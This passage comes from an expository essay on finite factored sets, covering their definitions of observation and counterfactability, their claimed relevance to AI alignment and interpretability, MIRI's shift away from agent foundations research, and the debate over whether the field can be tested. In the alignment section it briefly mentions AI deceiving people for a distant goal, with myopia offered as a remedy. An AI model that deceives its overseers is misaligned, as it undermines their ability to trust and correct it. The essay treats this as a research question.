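The theory also does not yet cover continuous time. Mayer thinks it "highly likely" that the theory can be extended to processes that move in steps, because the probabilities for each step can change separately. In continuous time they cannot, because changing the probabilities that link two moments generally destroys the property that the future depends on the past only through the present. The hoped-for account of physics depends on solving this problem.

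### Embedded agency

For agents, Garrabrant proposed factored sets as a replacement for his Cartesian frames. A factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that does not record which factor is the agent and which the environment. The most developed proposal is a definition of observation. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and W everything the agent cares about. A observes E if two conditions hold:

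- A is orthogonal to whether E happens.
- Given that E does not happen, A is orthogonal to W.

When both hold, the agent can safely choose as though E were certain. For example, someone sees rain and decides whether to take an umbrella. The decision doesn't influence the rain, and it changes nothing on dry days, because the question of what to do about rain never comes up then. An agent observes a whole variable, such as the colour of a traffic light, if its choice splits into separate choices, one for each value, and each matters only when that value occurs.

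The definition gives less obvious answers in two puzzles from decision theory. In Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes are see-through, and the predictor fills the large box only if it foresees that the player, on seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 in the other box. The first condition fails even when the player sees a full box, because whether the box is full depends on what the player would do.

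The other puzzle is Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the player would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. The player's choice has no effect on the coin, so the first condition holds. The second fails because the choice affects what the player would have received on heads. Being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, although paying after tails looks like a pure loss.

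Someone who would take both transparent boxes will object that the player does observe the money, which is true in the ordinary sense. Garrabrant's definition is about what an agent may take for granted when it chooses, and it treats the influence of a prediction like any other influence. It therefore makes the opposing view of these puzzles precise, but gives the objector no new reason to accept that view.

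Counterfactability concerns the question "what if X had been different?" In the 2021 version, a variable is counterfactable if its value determines the value of every factor in its history. With three-bit strings, the first bit is counterfactable, because we can change it and leave the others alone. Whether the first two bits match is not counterfactable, because if the string is 000, a mismatch could mean 100 or 010, and the question doesn't specify which. This ambiguity is harmless if we care only about something that depends on the match and the third bit, since both changes then have the same result. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable relative to another variable W if, once we know the first variable, its history gives no further information about W. This explains well why some counterfactual questions seem clear and others do not.

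In November 2022 MIRI's Garrabrant returned to finite factored sets in a post called "Counterfactability", most of which he had written about a year earlier. The post applies the theory to single events and uses it to express two rival kinds of counterfactual, evidential ones about what an event would be evidence for and causal ones about what it would bring about. Garrabrant did not endorse either, and expected to regret some of the definitions. Most of the posts that followed, by Mayer and Wache, were about probability and causal graphs.

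Garrabrant's proposal to break causal loops by treating a forecast as a coarse copy of the outcome also remains a sketch. A small model of a game of Go shows that the proposal is consistent. In the model, one factor determines who wins, a second determines which of several equally good moves the player makes, and a third determines the remaining details. The forecast depends on the first factor, the move on the first two, and the full outcome on all three. Each is strictly before the next, so there is no loop.

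But in this model the choice of move makes no difference to who wins. This is unavoidable, because a forecast that comes before the move cannot depend on any factor that enters only with the move. If the forecast exactly summarises part of the outcome, that part cannot depend on such a factor either. A player choosing between a winning move and a losing one needs a forecast for each move, and all but one of these forecasts are about games that never take place. Those forecasts are not coarse versions of the actual outcome, so the proposal does not yet cover them.

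## Does the framework help to align real AI systems?

Nobody seems to have used finite factored sets to train, inspect or control a real AI system. The case for their relevance therefore rests on argument, and Garrabrant's own argument has several steps between the mathematics and AI safety.

### From existential risk to a theory of time

At the start of the talk that MIRI transcribed, Garrabrant said that his main motivation was to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He then listed the steps that lead from this aim to what he called "weird math and philosophy". With the reasons he gave elsewhere, the chain looks like this:

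| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Aligning advanced AI would reduce existential risk | Assumed |
| To align AI, researchers must become less confused about agency | Mostly assumed, with one example |
| For that, they need a theory of agents that are part of their world | Argued: existing theories such as AIXI leave such agents out |
| That theory needs a new account of time and abstraction | Argued: an agent that forecasts its own future seems to create causal loops |
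| Finite factored sets provide this account | Theorems about independence and order, but only sketches about agents |

The second step is the least secure, since plenty of alignment research goes ahead without a theory of agency. When Filan asked for a more practical question that depends on one, Garrabrant chose myopia, an idea he associated with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A myopic AI would pursue only near-term results, which should give it less reason to deceive people for a distant goal. Garrabrant said that when he tries to work out what myopia means, he wants a better notion of time and of the boundary between an agent and its environment.

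Filan suggested using ordinary clock time and building an AI that optimises only for the next ten seconds. Garrabrant answered that nobody can look at a system and tell whether it is doing that. That is a good answer, but the problem it raises is identifying an AI's goals, which could be just as hard with a perfect theory of time. Garrabrant also admitted that the thought he had been trying to recall was more about counterfactuals and the agent's boundary.

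He defended the work in general terms by saying that practical questions keep leading him back to the same obstacles, so he prefers to study those obstacles directly. This is a sensible way for a researcher to choose a topic, but it gives other people less reason to expect that a solution would help them, because they may be stuck on something else.

Garrabrant planned to use factored sets wherever he would otherwise draw a causal graph of an agent, mostly without probabilities. Inferring order from data was not his main aim, so the lack of a general inference method counts less against his plan than it might seem. The shortage of work on agents is a more serious objection. On its page for the online sequence, MIRI promised future writing on embedded agency, but little appeared after Garrabrant's 2022 post on counterfactuals.

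### Concepts inside a neural network

Garrabrant thought the strongest case for factored sets was instead that they might help people find out which concepts an AI uses. To oversee an AI, people need to know what it is trying to do, and knowing its concepts would help. The framework can pick out blue over grue from data alone, so perhaps something similar could pick out the concepts inside a neural network.

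The pack of cards shows what he meant. Suppose a small network takes the cards as input, and one of its neurons fires for a 1 and another fires for grue. A researcher who studies the neurons separately will find that they represent number and grueness, and that the two correlate. No single neuron represents colour, but these two together do, because a card is blue exactly when both fire or neither does. The researcher can define this combination as a new variable and will find that, as in the original pack, it is independent of number.

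Filan objected that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the concepts that a system uses. For example, a second network could have one neuron for number and one for colour. Together, these neurons would carry the same information about each card as the first network's pair, so the test would pick out number and colour in both networks. The result describes the cards but does not reveal how either network represents them. This difference in representation may not matter if variables are nothing more than the information they carry, as Garrabrant holds. But it matters to an engineer who wants to change the number and keep the colour, because that requires altering both neurons in the first network but only one in the second.

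Garrabrant replied that researchers may find networks confusing because they treat neurons as the basic units, when the neurons could be a grue-like mixture of whatever the network is really computing. He wanted an objective way to find the natural parts of a computation. Filan agreed that something was missing, and complained that researchers seemed to choose methods for splitting up a network's activity because they gave good results, without a theory of why they should. But Garrabrant did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics to networks directly. He said he had stumbled on his proof of concept while thinking about agents, and he took this as a reason to do abstract research, because an abstract idea can turn out to be useful somewhere unexpected.

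Another difficulty is that the concepts that matter in real data are rarely independent. Eyes and noses, for instance, usually appear together in photographs, so a test would have to account for faces before it could treat eyes and noses as separate. Researchers can also experiment freely on a neural network by setting a neuron to any value and running the network again, so a method for inferring causal order without experiments is less useful there than in epidemiology, although the problem of choosing the right variables remains.

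In 2021 Rohin Shah thought the framework suited deep learning, in which networks learn their own features, because existing causal models start from features that someone has already chosen. But he noted that nobody had yet applied it to learned features or to embedded agency, "beyond a few examples of causal inference". In 2024 Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they were interested in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, but did not develop the idea. No published application seems to have followed.

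Causal abstraction, a rival approach, has got further. Researchers using it describe a system with two separate causal models, one detailed and one simple, and define a translation between them. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that others have already used this on neural networks. They suggest that it needs separate models only because one causal graph cannot hold both a detailed variable and its summary. A single model would be tidier, but they do not show that it would reveal anything about a network that causal abstraction misses.

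### Reception

The first reactions were enthusiastic. MIRI (2021) called the framework "one of MIRI's largest results to date". The moderators of LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion takes place, recommended the talk to all readers. In their announcement, they praised what appeared to be "substantive improvements on the Pearlian paradigm".

Some people who admired the framework still found it hard to use. One reader who had thought about it for a year or two reported still going back to causal graphs. The reader was not sure why, but suspected that a dislike of combinatorics was part of the reason. Garrabrant told Filan that he too pictured a graph when thinking about one of his own examples, and that he could not picture conditional orthogonality as well as d-separation. He called this a bad sign, though not a strong one while the framework was new. The difficulty matters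 because Garrabrant wanted a tool that people could think with in place of graphs, though it does not make the theorems any worse.

There is little sign that academic causality researchers have adopted the framework. The 2024 paper has two university authors, Leon Lang (Amsterdam) and Holger Dell (Frankfurt and Copenhagen), but they worked on it with the framework's developers. Causality researchers also had some of the same tools before. Garrabrant and colleagues cite an earlier method that infers direction between two binary variables by testing whether functions of them are independent. A reader of the 2021 talk pointed out a similar textbook technique for numbers. One predicts Y from X with a straight line, and if the errors are independent of X, then Y probably comes after X. This technique has the same trouble with the heights of fathers and sons. The framework explains such tests within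 one general theory, but researchers don't need it just to run them.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI had little hope for its own research even while Garrabrant was developing the framework. In 2022 an employee wrote online that the institute would concentrate its resources on any idea that offered a "significant amount of hope", but that none did. The employee said MIRI still funded several directions because they offered a "tiny scrap of hope". This was the employee's personal understanding of MIRI's position, with input from colleagues, and it did not assess finite factored sets separately.

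MIRI then made public communication and policy its main work, as Harlan Stewart reported in its newsletter in 2024. Its leaders had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI development for a long period. That June, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. MIRI praised the team's work as "stellar", but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had originally sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it a separate group with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella.

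A commenter on LessWrong found this puzzling, because the point of a pause is to use the extra time, and an organisation that campaigns for one should want to fund the research it would make possible. A MIRI representative answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and regarded agent foundations as better than nothing, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in the field to keep supporting it. That reply is consistent, but it changes the reason for the decision. A shortage of time would matter much less during a long pause, so the decision must also rest on doubts about the research itself, which MIRI did not explain in its announcement.

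After leaving MIRI, Duleba wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) that the institute had continued alignment research, but as a much smaller share of its work. A permanent halt to AI was not the goal, so the world would still need a technical solution. Another employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

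Some outsiders thought the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. One had drafted an open letter against the split, partly because theory might become much more valuable once AI systems could help with the research, but changed their mind after talking to the team. The researchers did not quickly find a new organisation. A network called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former members and received relatively little. Garrabrant's latest published work seems to be the factored space models paper of December 2024, which still lists MIRI as his affiliation. Sam Eisenstat, one of his co-authors, has written a separate theory of concepts called condensation.

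All of this is weak evidence about finite factored sets in particular, because MIRI judged a whole field by how soon it might produce useful results and did not report any flaw in the framework.

### Can agent foundations be tested?

A broader dispute concerns agent foundations as a whole. Alex Altair argued in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians may study any axioms they like, while agent foundations researchers want to understand something real. But these researchers work almost entirely by proving theorems, and are still unsure which mathematical objects to study. Altair saw no use for experiments, because powerful agents did not yet exist and would be too dangerous to build as a test, and existing models did not display the behaviour in question. Altair thought researchers needed to better understand the facts they already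 had.

An anonymous critic replied that humans already exist, as do AI models that act somewhat like agents and cost little to test. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the critic asked, why trust it about the first powerful AI, which may be just as messy? The critic also wanted the theory to establish how far such systems are agents, which looks like a question for observation.

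Altair answered that the critic had taken "experiments" to mean any contact with reality, and said that after a little over three years of work there was not yet a theory to test. Once there was, Altair would look for ways to apply it, and hoped for testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is a fair account of early research, but it fits poorly with the original post's claim that existing models do not display the behaviour. If they do not, a theory of that behaviour will not predict much about them. That claim also gets weaker as AI agents become more capable.

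The two sides draw different lessons from the history of science. The critic argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that did not. Another commenter, aysja, answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that reasoning from first principles produced relativity, information theory and the Turing machine. A few successes of that size could justify many failures. The critic replied that such theories succeeded because scientists later tested them with experiments. That is true of relativity but less true of Turing's theory, which needed proofs, though its full importance became clear only after people built real computers.

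*Agent foundations* also relies on Turing for its analogy between the field and computer science. Altair wrote that Turing studied computation to build better computers, but two commenters pointed out that he was answering a question in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. The correction arguably helps Altair, because it means that useful theory can come from people who aren't trying to be useful. A more serious problem for the analogy is that computation may be a special case. Unlike many other intuitive ideas, it turned out to have a clean mathematical definition, and nobody knows yet whether agency has one.

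Nate Showell, another commenter, compared agent foundations to string theory, a branch of physics that critics accuse of studying conditions no experiment can reach. Showell thought the field did the same by reasoning about idealised superintelligence. Altair replied that most of the field does not, and gave Garrabrant as one example. Finite factored sets support that reply, because their examples are bits, cards and gases, and anyone could try the framework on today's data. But Showell also complained that the field had failed to connect its models to real AI systems, and that is true of finite factored sets too.

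The field has made at least one successful prediction about existing models, though it has no bearing on factored sets. Cole Wyeth expected language models to do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting sequences from the universal distribution. This distribution is the mathematical ideal of prediction behind AIXI, and it favours patterns that short programs can produce. Wyeth reported that the models did do reasonably well, but called the connection to theory "very loose".

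The critic had quoted Richard Ngo to argue against reasoning about intelligence as if it were physics. Ngo joined the discussion to say that he had changed his mind dramatically and now thinks that even sociology and ethics should be more like physics. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a follow-up from November 2025, concluded that the discussion had not settled what the field is.

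In 2026 another LessWrong post compared parts of the field to the work of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who wrote his theories in algebraic symbols. The post criticized researchers for arguing by metaphor and then adding mathematics, which makes their assumptions hard to find. Commenters replied that it gave too few examples, and that it accused the field of being both too vague and too formal. The criticism would fail against Garrabrant's theorems, because their assumptions are explicit. It has more force against the steps that are supposed to connect the theorems to alignment.

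One participant in that exchange had given a lecture asking why researchers did not apply their theories to modern language models, for example by investigating whether a model's internal calculations resemble logical induction. The lecturer said that most attempts so far amounted to asking models what they would do in Newcomb's problem. Someone else defended the theorists, arguing that experiments on superintelligence are impossible until it exists, and that nobody knows whether the results of today's experiments will apply to it. A third participant thought that they probably would, at least in part, because future systems will develop out of present ones. The defender answered that an AI might invent entirely new kinds of AI. That could make today's experiments irrelevant, but it would do the same to any theory that does not hold for the new kinds.
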